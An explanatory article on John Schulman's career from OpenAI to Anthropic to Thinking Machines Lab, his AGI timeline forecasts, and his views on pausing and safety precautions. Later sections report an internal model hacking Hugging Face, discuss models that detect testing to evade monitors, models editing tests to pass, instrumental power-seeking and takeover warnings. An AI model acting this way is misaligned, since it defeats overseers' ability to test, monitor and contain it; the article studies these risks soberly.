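# John Schulman's AGI timeline statements and his moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab

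## Who is John Schulman, and why do people follow what he says about AGI?

John Schulman is an artificial intelligence researcher who cofounded OpenAI in 2015 and led the work there that produced ChatGPT. He moved to a rival, Anthropic, in August 2024 and to a startup, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. Since 2022 he has publicly estimated several times when AI will be able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that AGI "could be two or three years" away, and they discussed what developers should do if it came that soon.

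OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models, which are programs that generate text. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the competing Claude models. Thinking Machines Lab is former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati's company. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that it was valued at $12 billion in January 2026. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint* that Schulman joined the company after about six months at Anthropic.

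### From robotics to ChatGPT

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and, briefly, neuroscience at Berkeley. He then earned a doctorate in computer science there, working on robotics and reinforcement learning, according to his Stanford HAI biography. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. He cofounded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before he finished the degree, according to Manke's interview for the university.

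Schulman's early reputation rests on two algorithms. A reinforcement learning program produces its own training data by acting, so one bad update can spoil the data for the next. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from his dissertation, limits how far each update can move the program's behavior from what it was before. Its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), achieves much the same stability more simply, by giving no extra credit for changing an action's probability beyond a fixed ratio. In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Schulman agreed with host Robin Chauhan's remark that people were still using PPO in nearly its original form.

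By then he had switched to working on language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had interested him in scaling up such models but had not convinced him that they would transform the field. GPT-3 convinced him a year later, and he redirected his own research and his team's. His old specialty, reinforcement learning, turned out to be useful for this work. It requires a reward, which a programmer can write down for a game or a simulator, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so people have to judge the model's outputs. His main problem became how to turn those judgments into a reward.

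Schulman was a coauthor of WebGPT, a 2021 project that connected a language model to a text-based web browser. The model issued search commands, clicked links, saved useful quotations, and then wrote an answer with citations. OpenAI had tried something similar years before with World of Bits, which worked from the pixels on the screen, but had dropped it as premature. The WebGPT team began with trivia questions, found that web search raised accuracy fairly easily, and moved on to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of anything from science to current events. Citations let raters check answers on topics they often knew nothing about. Schulman told Chauhan that the project also settled whether a model trained mostly on finished essays and chats could carry out a process of many steps, which he had considered an open question at the start.

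ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. People who ask a question usually want to ask a follow-up, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation, and built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. They initially planned to include web browsing, but the model had enough built-in knowledge that browsing mattered less than they had expected. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and by Schulman's account people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while because the version tuned to follow instructions was so impressive, though he said it was also unreliable and sometimes unhinged. The team eventually mixed the instruction-following data with the chat data. Schulman had come to appreciate that the people writing and rating examples knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave in a chat, while completing a text helpfully was a vaguer task. Some faults were also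 surprisingly easy to fix. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a car, and about 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things mostly fixed this, even for abilities that the examples did not mention.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Schulman co-led the team responsible for this kind of training until 2024.

### How developers train a chat model

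Schulman divides training into two parts. The first, pre-training, teaches a model to imitate the text of the web, including code. The model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts it to maximize the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the actual tokens. A model trained this way tends to be well calibrated. Of the tokens to which it gives an 80% probability, about 80% turn out to be right. OpenAI's researchers did not always expect much from pre-training. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, published in Chinese, describes a 2026 discussion in which Schulman recalled an early intuition at the company that the interesting part of the prediction error was so small that noise would drown it out.

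Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text in the style of almost anyone who writes online. If asked a question, it may answer, tell a joke, or produce more questions. Post-training, a later and much smaller stage, narrows this range to a single persona, a helpful assistant. It also changes the goal from imitating text to producing answers that people find useful. In May 2024 Schulman attributed most of GPT-4's improvement since its release to post-training.

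The best known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people show how to do the task well, and the model learns to copy them. Next, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Suppose the question is why leaves turn red in autumn. Answer A says that trees stop replacing their green pigment and that many species make a red one, and it cites a botany page. A careful rater picks it over answer B, which is three times as long and has a warmer tone but says that frost burns the leaves.

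Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a lead of 1.5 points means about an 82% chance that the person chooses A. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model toward high-scoring answers. This works only up to a point, because the reward model copies human judgment imperfectly and the chat model learns to exploit its errors. Developers therefore collect comparisons of the new answers, refit the reward model, and repeat the reinforcement learning.

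Schulman was frank with Chauhan about how crude this was. A rater might spend half an hour comparing two WebGPT answers, and the training used only the final choice, one bit of information. His colleagues had also collected ratings for coherence and factual accuracy, which hardly helped. Random disagreement among raters worried him less than consistent bias, such as the common preference for longer answers, which would favor Answer B. Still, the method worked. InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions, did about as well by his estimate as an ordinary model a hundred times larger. (He said that he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure.)

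All of this trained the chat model one reply at a time, with a score for each answer. Long-horizon reinforcement learning applies rewards to tasks with many steps, such as a coding project in which the model writes several files, runs them, looks at the output and tries again. The reward may come only at the end, or a supervisor may score each step. In 2022 Schulman said he had not yet seen a case in his own work that required this, but expected to. By May 2024 he thought it was one of the main ways models would improve, since most training data still covered single steps and there was a lot of easy progress to make. The hope was that models would learn to stay on course over a long task and recover from their own mistakes. Patel described the length of a task by how long a person would need for it, such as five minutes, an hour or a week. Researchers now use "time horizon" to mean the length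 of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### Alignment and AGI

Schulman told Chauhan that he sees alignment, as distinct from capability, mostly as the "problem of getting the model to try to do the right thing". A base model may contain the correct answer to a question and still give a wrong one, because it is imitating the sort of person who would get it wrong. Further training that draws out the correct answer improves the model's alignment without teaching it new facts. By this definition, much of the work that made ChatGPT a good product was also alignment work. This helps explain how Schulman could be both co-leader of post-training and head of alignment science at OpenAI, the roles listed in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024).

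The definition leaves two harder problems. The first is that people can rate answers about autumn leaves but will struggle to rate work that is beyond them. In 2022 Schulman was exploring one response, part of a line of work called scalable oversight, in which a second model critiques the first model's answer and the human rater reads both before judging. The second problem is deciding what the right thing is. Schulman agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sat on his doctoral committee, that a powerful system should remain uncertain about what people want, and he saw RLHF as a practical step in that direction. Four years later he was still stressing this problem. According to 张, he believes that specifying the goal comes first in alignment, and that post-training teams are large because people have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations.

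AGI is a looser term, and there is no agreed test for it. The trouble is that it refers to breadth of ability, while the abilities of actual models are very uneven. A model can beat experts at one task and fail at another that seems easier, so passing any particular test does not show that it can do the rest. Schulman predicted in 2022 that people would proclaim several models to be AGI and then find, after using them for a while, that they were "not quite there". He described the same cycle in September 2026 to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, in a repeating loop.)

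Anyone who gives a date for AGI therefore has to say which definition they mean. When a TalkRL listener asked for his median estimate, the date by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, Schulman answered with a date for AI doing "most jobs" better than people. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses a more specific definition. It includes AI that could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would, and that could do virtually all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most fields. Software alone could meet that definition, while "most jobs", if Schulman meant it literally, would include a great deal of physical work. In May 2024 he gave no definition, although Patel had just been asking about a model that would be as good to work with as a human colleague.

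### What his estimates rest on

Schulman's estimates are worth taking seriously mainly because he was running the training whose results he was forecasting. When he said in May 2024 that models would soon handle whole coding projects, he was partly describing what he expected his own team to do next. He was also working with versions of GPT-4 in 2022, months before the public could use it. He has stayed close to the work as chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, which in July 2026 released a 975-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, described in *Inkling* (2026).

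But these are one person's judgments, given in conversation. The 2022 estimate answered a question that Chauhan picked because it had many likes on Twitter. The May 2024 estimate for his own job, "Maybe five years", answered the last question of a long interview. He gave no probabilities or calculations for either. Being an insider had not made him a reliable forecaster, since by his own account AI progressed faster after GPT-2 than he had expected. He also had a professional stake in the technology's success, though nothing in the interviews suggests this shaped his answers.

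| Date | Post or statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Cofounds OpenAI | Manke |
| 2022 | Becomes co-leader of post-training at OpenAI, a post he holds until 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| 2022 | Expects AI to do most jobs better than people in "five years or so" | Chauhan |
| May 2024 | Says AGI "could be two or three years" away; gives "Maybe five years" as the median for AI replacing his own job | Patel |
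| August 2024 | Leaves OpenAI for Anthropic | SiliconANGLE |
| February 2025 | Leaves Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab | Goldman |
| September 2026 | As chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, expects a usable AI remote worker in about a year, a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity in two years, and AI better than top experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three to four years | 张 |

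## When did Schulman expect AGI, and how have his estimates held up?

In his three main interviews about AGI, in October 2022, May 2024 and September 2026, Schulman gave rough dates for several related events, such as AI doing most jobs better than people or replacing him at work, but no median date for AGI itself. Of his estimates, he committed least to the one behind the 2024 interview's title, that AGI "could be two or three years" away.

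### The exchange in May 2024

Patel released the interview on May 15, 2024. AGI came up in a discussion of long-horizon training. Patel suggested that models might already be as smart as the smartest people from one token to the next, and that their main problem was losing coherence after about five minutes. He asked whether to expect human-level AI right away if training fixed that.

Schulman did not think so. He expected other deficits to leave models stuck or make their decisions worse than a person's. When Patel asked what these might be, he mentioned taste and the ability to deal with ambiguity, which human experts use in work such as research. He also listed "mundane" limits, such as models' ability to use ordinary software or act in the physical world, but thought these would slow progress only temporarily.

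Patel then described a model that would be as good to work with as a human colleague, and asked what was wrong with expecting it soon. Schulman said that models also struggled to think hard and to pay attention to what people asked, and that he would not expect a little more coherence to be enough for AGI. But he admitted he could not say exactly which weaknesses would stop a model from being "a fully functional colleague". Patel said that OpenAI should then be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon, and Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable.

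Patel then asked what the plan would be if AGI arrived in the next year, and Schulman talked about being careful if it came "way sooner than expected". Patel described a scenario in which AGI arrived next year and OpenAI held back while other companies caught up. Schulman called the game theory tough, then interrupted himself to say that he did not think AGI would arrive next year, though the scenario was still useful to discuss. "It could be two or three years instead," he added. Patel said that was still pretty soon, and Schulman agreed.

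He may have meant that AGI had a real chance of arriving by 2026 or 2027, or he may just have been moving the hypothetical to a date he could take more seriously. Neither reading makes the date a median estimate, and a later part of the interview suggests that it was not his central expectation. Schulman did not mention AGI when Patel asked for his "modal scenario" (the course of events he thought most likely) for the next few years. He described models that would keep improving, take on longer programming projects, help with research and spread through the economy, and he hoped that people would still be directing them.

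In his last question, Patel asked for Schulman's median timeline for AI replacing his job. Schulman said "Maybe five years", which points to about May 2029. The two answers are compatible, since someone whose median for an event is five years away can also think that it might happen in two or three.

### How the hedge became a forecast

Patel titled the episode "Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI", but Schulman never mentions 2027 in the interview. The year seems to come from adding three, the larger of his two numbers, to 2024. Patel also used "Plan for AGI 2025" as the title of the chapter containing the hypothetical, although Schulman had said he did not expect AGI that year.

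The title then spread without the conversation when a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Cofounder John Schulman Interview*, reproduced it as a headline with the list of chapters. Anyone who saw only the headline would have thought an OpenAI cofounder had predicted AGI for 2027. A skeptical comment in the thread said that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that week, would spread AI more widely but showed little sign of deeper progress.

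Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, listened to the whole interview and had a different objection. He suspected that Schulman and others at OpenAI were using a very weak definition of AGI. He also thought that Schulman had not fully considered what it would mean for an AI to do his job. (An AI that could run post-training at OpenAI could presumably help to build its own successor.)

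A weak definition of AGI would explain why Schulman's number for AGI was lower than his number for his own job, since the first systems called AGI might need a few more years before they could replace him. But the gap could be explained just as well by one number being a possibility and the other a median. Schulman had also spoken of AGI and a fully functional colleague almost interchangeably a few moments earlier, and such a colleague is a fairly demanding standard. The stronger, narrower objection is that Schulman never said what he meant by AGI, so even after the dates have passed, people can still disagree about whether it has arrived.

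### His estimates in 2022 and 2026

Play Podcasts dates the earlier interview, on *TalkRL*, to October 18, 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Asked for his median date for AGI, Schulman said that it was not too far away but that he expected many false starts. He then gave an estimate for a different event, saying that AI would be able to do most current jobs better than humans in "five years or so". He stressed that this did not mean all jobs. He thought people would want to keep humans in control of some things, and he expected a gradual process over the next 10 or 15 years.

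Chauhan opened the episode with a clip of only the five-year estimate, so listeners heard it half an hour before the qualifications. The estimate was also about what AI would be able to do, so it could be right even if employers kept hiring people for work that AI did better.

The third set of estimates comes from the episode Patel released on September 11, 2026. Schulman's fellow guests were Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open source models, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. At the end, Patel asked all three for quick timeline estimates, and 张 reported their answers on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

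| Event | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remote worker that can carry out complex month-long projects and work with others | About 1 year for a usable version, better at some things than others | 3 years | About 1 year with good programming interfaces, 2 years if it has to use a browser |
| Tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| AI better than top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years, longer in neglected fields | 5 to 10 years |

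Schulman expected AI research to be one of the easier fields for AI, because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill gave a longer estimate because he saw his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment as the bottleneck. These figures are second-hand and therefore approximate. 张 writes in the introduction to the same article that all three guests found a tenfold gain within two years credible, which does not fit O'Neill's answer.

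The next table puts Schulman's own forecasts together. The implied dates are simple additions to the date of each interview.

| Date said | Event | Implied date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Several models proclaimed as AGI, then found wanting | None given | Has happened |
| October 2022 | AI can do most jobs better than people | 2027 | Not yet due, unlikely if it includes physical jobs |
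| October 2022 | Gradual process, with humans kept in control of some work | 2032 to 2037 | Not yet due |
| May 2024 | AI can carry out a whole coding project | May 2025 to May 2026 | Came true for projects of hours, less reliably for longer ones |
| May 2024 | AGI "could" arrive (roughly, a fully functional AI colleague) | May 2026 to May 2027 | Window still open, has not happened by that standard |
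| May 2024 | AI replaces his own job (median) | 2029 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Usable but uneven AI remote worker | 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | AI researchers ten times as productive | 2028 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work | 2029 to 2030 | Not yet due |

Schulman's later dates are mostly for harder events, so they don't by themselves show that he keeps postponing AGI. Beating the best experts at everything done on a computer is much harder than doing most jobs better than the people who now hold them. The fairest comparison is probably between his 2024 estimate for his own job and his 2026 estimate for expert-level work, since his job is computer-based research. If that kind of work is relatively easy for AI, as he believes, AI should be able to do his job somewhat before it beats every expert in every field. That would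 still be around 2029, so his estimate for his own job seems to have barely changed in more than two years.

### Whole coding projects

Among Schulman's forecasts whose dates have passed, the clearest is about programming. In May 2024 he said that "even in one or two years" models would be able to carry out a whole coding project from high-level instructions. At the time, he said, they typically suggested how to write a single function.

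Products that worked this way appeared on schedule. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May 2025, almost exactly a year after the interview. Both could edit files across a project, run the tests and use the error messages to correct their own work.

The best evidence of how large a project AI models could handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models of spring 2024 had a horizon of about four minutes, close to the five minutes that Patel had guessed. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In February 2026, still inside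 Schulman's window, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

That model was much less dependable than the headline number makes it seem. It succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people only about an hour. On a logistic curve through those two points, it would finish roughly two thirds of four-hour tasks. The headline number was also hard to estimate, because a tester needs tasks that take people that long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR had to add longer ones.

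Still, this forecast was hardly a safe bet in 2024, because it required progress to speed up. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. At the older rate, a four-minute horizon would have grown to only 36 minutes in two years, too short for a whole project. Schulman expected faster progress because developers had barely begun to train models on long tasks. The same analysis linked the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

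The slowdown had not come by November 2026. That month, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so this number is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

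Schulman had been less sure about the shape of the progress. He raised the possibility of "phase transitions", in which a model that reached a certain level could suddenly handle much longer tasks, since people seem to use the same mental processes to plan for next month and for ten years ahead. METR's averages show fast but fairly steady growth in task length. 张 reports that O'Neill offered a way to reconcile the two in the 2026 discussion. A model may jump from passing a particular task 0.5% of the time to 90%, but an average over dozens of such tasks looks smooth.

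Schulman's record compares well with those of other forecasters. In October 2026, AI writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September. Schulman also underestimated progress after GPT-2, but his coding forecast was about right. That one success is limited evidence of forecasting skill, especially since his own team was working on the problem.

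### Bottlenecks and false starts

Schulman's 2024 view of the obstacles has also held up fairly well. In September 2026 he told Patel that researchers are still slowed down where models have worse judgment or cannot check their own work well enough. He said a model may write far more code than a person, but it does not make that person 100 times more productive. This is close to his earlier point about taste and ambiguity. METR's time horizons don't measure much of how models handle either, because most of its tasks have clear goals.

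Schulman may have been too optimistic about the mundane obstacles. More than two years after he said such barriers would probably not last long, O'Neill's estimate for an AI remote worker was one year, or two if it had to work through a browser.

Schulman may also have underestimated the problem of memory. In 2024 Patel asked him about a kind of learning that would fall between training, which produces one fixed model for everyone, and the context window, the text that a model can consider at once and loses afterward. Schulman agreed that something was missing there, but he thought context windows of 100,000 to a million tokens were long enough that this often wasn't the bottleneck. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thought that the models' limited ability to learn seriously limited their usefulness. He called it "totally wrong" to think that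 a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Schulman's 2022 prediction that people would proclaim models to be AGI too early has come true. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, called OpenAI's o3 model AGI when it came out in April 2025. By September 2026 Schulman described this as a familiar cycle, in which people are amazed by a new model and then find that it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He said it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen. His description is weak evidence for his own prediction, but public reactions to new models clearly show the same pattern. However, the prediction was fairly likely to come true, because it had no deadline and there is no agreed test for AGI.

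### The estimates that are not yet due

The "two or three years" window runs from May 2026 to May 2027. If AGI means a fully functional colleague, it had not arrived by December 2026, and Schulman no longer seems to expect it by May 2027. In September he estimated that even a usable but uneven remote worker would arrive around September 2027. By a weaker definition, AGI might already be here. METR found in November that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

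If AGI has not arrived by May 2027, that will not show that Schulman was wrong, because "could" is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then and someone who gave it a 50% chance could both have said in 2024 that it could be two or three years. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If AGI did not arrive, the first person would get a penalty of 0.01 and the second would get 0.25.

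The 2022 estimate for most jobs, due around October 2027, is easier to judge and looks too early if taken literally. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), the AI forecaster Ege Erdil expected that by the next year AI would be able to control robots for simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is far short of doing most physical work better than people. The estimate has a better chance if Schulman was thinking only of office work.

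His latest estimate, expert-level AI in 2029 or 2030, falls between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

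## What did he say should be done if AGI came soon?

Schulman thought that if AGI came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might have to slow down, and the leading developers would have to agree on limits to avoid racing each other. He could not say what such a pause should wait for. He hoped developers could avoid the situation by releasing slightly better models often. In July 2026 he signed an open letter asking for the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

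### Slowing down together

In May 2024 Patel asked what the plan was if AGI arrived within about a year. Schulman said OpenAI "might want to slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. OpenAI would need a good grasp of what the system could and would do. He said researchers' understanding was still rudimentary in many ways.

Patel pointed out that OpenAI already tested its models before release, and asked what being careful would add. Schulman said it might mean not training the next, smarter version, or training it very carefully. He said OpenAI could also keep the system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, and could limit the scale of the release.

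These steps would achieve little if another company had a similar system and released it. Schulman therefore thought the larger developers would have to agree on limits to deployment or further training, and perhaps avoid some riskier kinds of training altogether. Otherwise they would all try to stay ahead and might compromise safety. He thought an agreement was possible because few organizations have the money and expertise to train the largest models, but he was less sure that it could last long.

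Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman said. When Patel pressed him, he said he wanted developers to solve the technical problems of alignment well enough that they could release very capable AI that acted as an extension of people's wills, and still prevent catastrophic misuse. That could be the goal of a pause, but it leaves open how anyone would know the goal had been reached.

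*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper by other researchers, offered a partial answer by proposing that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought AGI labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous enough is probably much harder.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

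Schulman preferred that developers keep releasing models that were each a little better than the last, with safety and alignment improving as much as capability. If things began to look scary, they could slow down. He wanted to avoid a point where everyone had to lock things down. Gradual releases let developers find problems while they are still fairly small, and make the behavior of one model a reasonable guide to the next.

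Small steps are less useful if a single training run produces a large jump in ability, which Schulman thought possible. He had no general test for whether such a model would be safe to release, but he suggested several precautions:

- Developers should simulate the deployment and have testers try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming), in conditions more likely to cause a failure than real use.
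- They should monitor the released model closely, perhaps with another system that looks for signs of trouble.
- They should have several layers of defense, so that they rely on the model's good behavior, its resistance to misuse and the monitoring together.
- They should test for misbehavior and for sudden gains in capability throughout long-horizon training.

The layers help more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But a model that can detect testing may both pass the tests and evade the monitor, which could bring the combined failure rate much closer to one in ten.

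Sandboxing has also proved less dependable than Schulman's brief mention of it might suggest. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described at least a partial halt at the company to deal with its alignment problems. Schulman had hoped that developers would slow down if things began to look scary, but this halt came after a model had attacked another company. In 2024 Schulman had also said there was no need to be scared of long-horizon training yet because it was still hard to get models to do anything coherent, but that reassurance no longer applies.

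### Would a model seek power?

Schulman also wanted developers to train models so that they had no reason to turn against their developers, and he did not think this was especially hard. He told Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe", even with very smart models. In his view, a model trained this way tries to produce a message that a person will like and is not concerned with anything else in the world.

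He then raised instrumental convergence, an old argument against this kind of confidence. Systems with very different goals may have reason to seek the same things, such as money, computing power or protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. A system could therefore seek power even if no one gave it that goal.

Schulman gave the example of asking a model to write a Flask app, a small web application built with a common programming toolkit. On a crude version of the argument, the model would first take over the world so that it could write excellent code. He found it hard to imagine why a model would do this for a fairly well specified task, but said that a task such as "make money" might lead to "some nefarious behavior". One likely reason is that making money, unlike writing a web app, is never finished, so the system can always use more resources.

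His second caveat was that a model using tools over a long series of actions might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its result, though he did not think it would necessarily have any goal beyond a very good result.

These caveats apply to much of how people now use AI. Developers train models on long tasks with tools, and companies have obvious reasons to give them open-ended commercial goals. The web app is also less clearly bounded than it looks. For example, if training rewards a model for passing automatic tests, the model may learn to edit the tests because that is easier than fixing the code.

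Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far more worried about AI seizing power than Schulman sounded in 2024. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he told Patel in November 2026 that an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Cheating on a test falls far short of seizing power, and Christiano's dates are his own judgment. But training on long tasks undermines Schulman's reason for feeling safe. A model optimizing for approval of a single message can do little except write a pleasing one, but a model with tools that is optimizing for a high score on a long task can also interfere with the people or programs that score it.

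### Keeping people in charge of companies

Later in the interview, Patel asked what would happen once AI could run entire firms. Schulman hoped people would keep overseeing the important decisions, even if the models could run a successful business on their own. He said AI would have no desires of its own unless developers put them there, so people could still decide what it should pursue.

Patel doubted that competition would allow this. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the part of a process that does not speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If human decisions take up a tenth of a firm's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole firm becomes about 5.3 times faster. A rival that also hands those decisions to AI becomes ten times faster, and the gap widens as AI improves.

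Schulman answered that if companies without people outcompeted companies with them, "you would obviously need some kind of regulation" requiring companies to keep people involved. Patel replied that governments would have to define which processes were important, monitor every company, and get every country, including China, to cooperate. Schulman agreed that this would be difficult, and said that either every country would have to accept the rule or the companies providing the models and infrastructure would have to impose it on their customers.

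He also questioned whether AI-run firms would be better, since they might do well most of the time but occasionally fail badly in an unusual situation. Making people liable for such failures could change the incentives, because a somewhat slower firm with human oversight might then cost its owners less. He thought it might be fine to let AI run firms if it turned out to be better at everything, completely benevolent, and more accountable than people are, but he considered that a long way off.

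In 2026 Schulman's company offered a more optimistic answer to Patel. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that AI can advance on its own in chess and mathematics because the goal is clear and no knowledge is hidden, but that most work depends on local know-how that workers keep updating and cannot fully write down. If that is true, firms that keep people involved may outperform those that don't, and there would be less need for regulation. The claim is convenient for a company that sells customizable AI, and it becomes weaker if AI learns to pick up local knowledge by itself. The company also wants its customers to be able to own and retrain their models, which would make it harder for providers to enforce a rule about human oversight.

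Patel also asked whether an aligned AI running a firm should serve its user or society. Schulman said that current RLHF might not be enough for such high stakes. He pointed to the Model Spec, a document OpenAI was about to release on how its models should behave. It covers how to balance the interests of users, software developers, OpenAI and the rest of humanity. He said models would mostly follow instructions, but OpenAI would block some uses that harmed other people.

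### Was the plan too weak?

Mowshowitz reviewed the interview shortly after OpenAI had made Schulman its head of alignment, and thought Schulman's response was far too weak given the stakes. Slowing down "a little bit" seemed inadequate to him if a company had just built AGI unexpectedly. He also thought Schulman was too quick to dismiss strange behavior on limited tasks. He expected the precautions to stop working against a system that could outsmart the people using them, especially if several assumptions failed at once.

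Even so, the interview pleasantly surprised him. He credited Schulman with admitting what he did not know and recognizing that people are likely to give the command "make money." He had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving suddenly at several companies, and thought Schulman's ideas pointed in roughly the right direction.

Schulman was improvising about a scenario he had just called unlikely, and his job at the time was to improve current models, so his "maybes" are poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done. These circumstances excuse his loose wording more than his lack of an answer. He had cofounded a company that was trying to build AGI, and he agreed that it was reasonable to plan for AGI arriving very soon, but he could not readily explain what a pause would be for.

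### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

The idea of a coordinated slowdown has since become much more popular inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers say that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, as Schulman argued in 2024.

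Schulman's name is first on the list. He wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted AI companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. So he still favored agreement among developers and still did not call for an immediate slowdown. Luke Drago, a colleague at Thinking Machines, signed with a warning that many pause proposals would put control of AI in a few hands (akrolsmir, 2026, saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier*).

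Mowshowitz stressed that the signers were asking for the option to slow down later. He thought this careful wording was why so many senior people had signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, objected that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz had made a similar objection to Schulman's plan two years earlier.

By September, some AI leaders wanted to slow down immediately. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". This answers Patel's question more definitely than Schulman did, although it requires developers to agree on the standards first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing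 risks could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with proposals for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait is easier to check than a safety standard, but it can run out before anyone has solved the problem. Amodei opposes a general pause.

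According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed it. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection to self-policing also applies to Schulman's approach, because he expected the largest developers to set their own limits.

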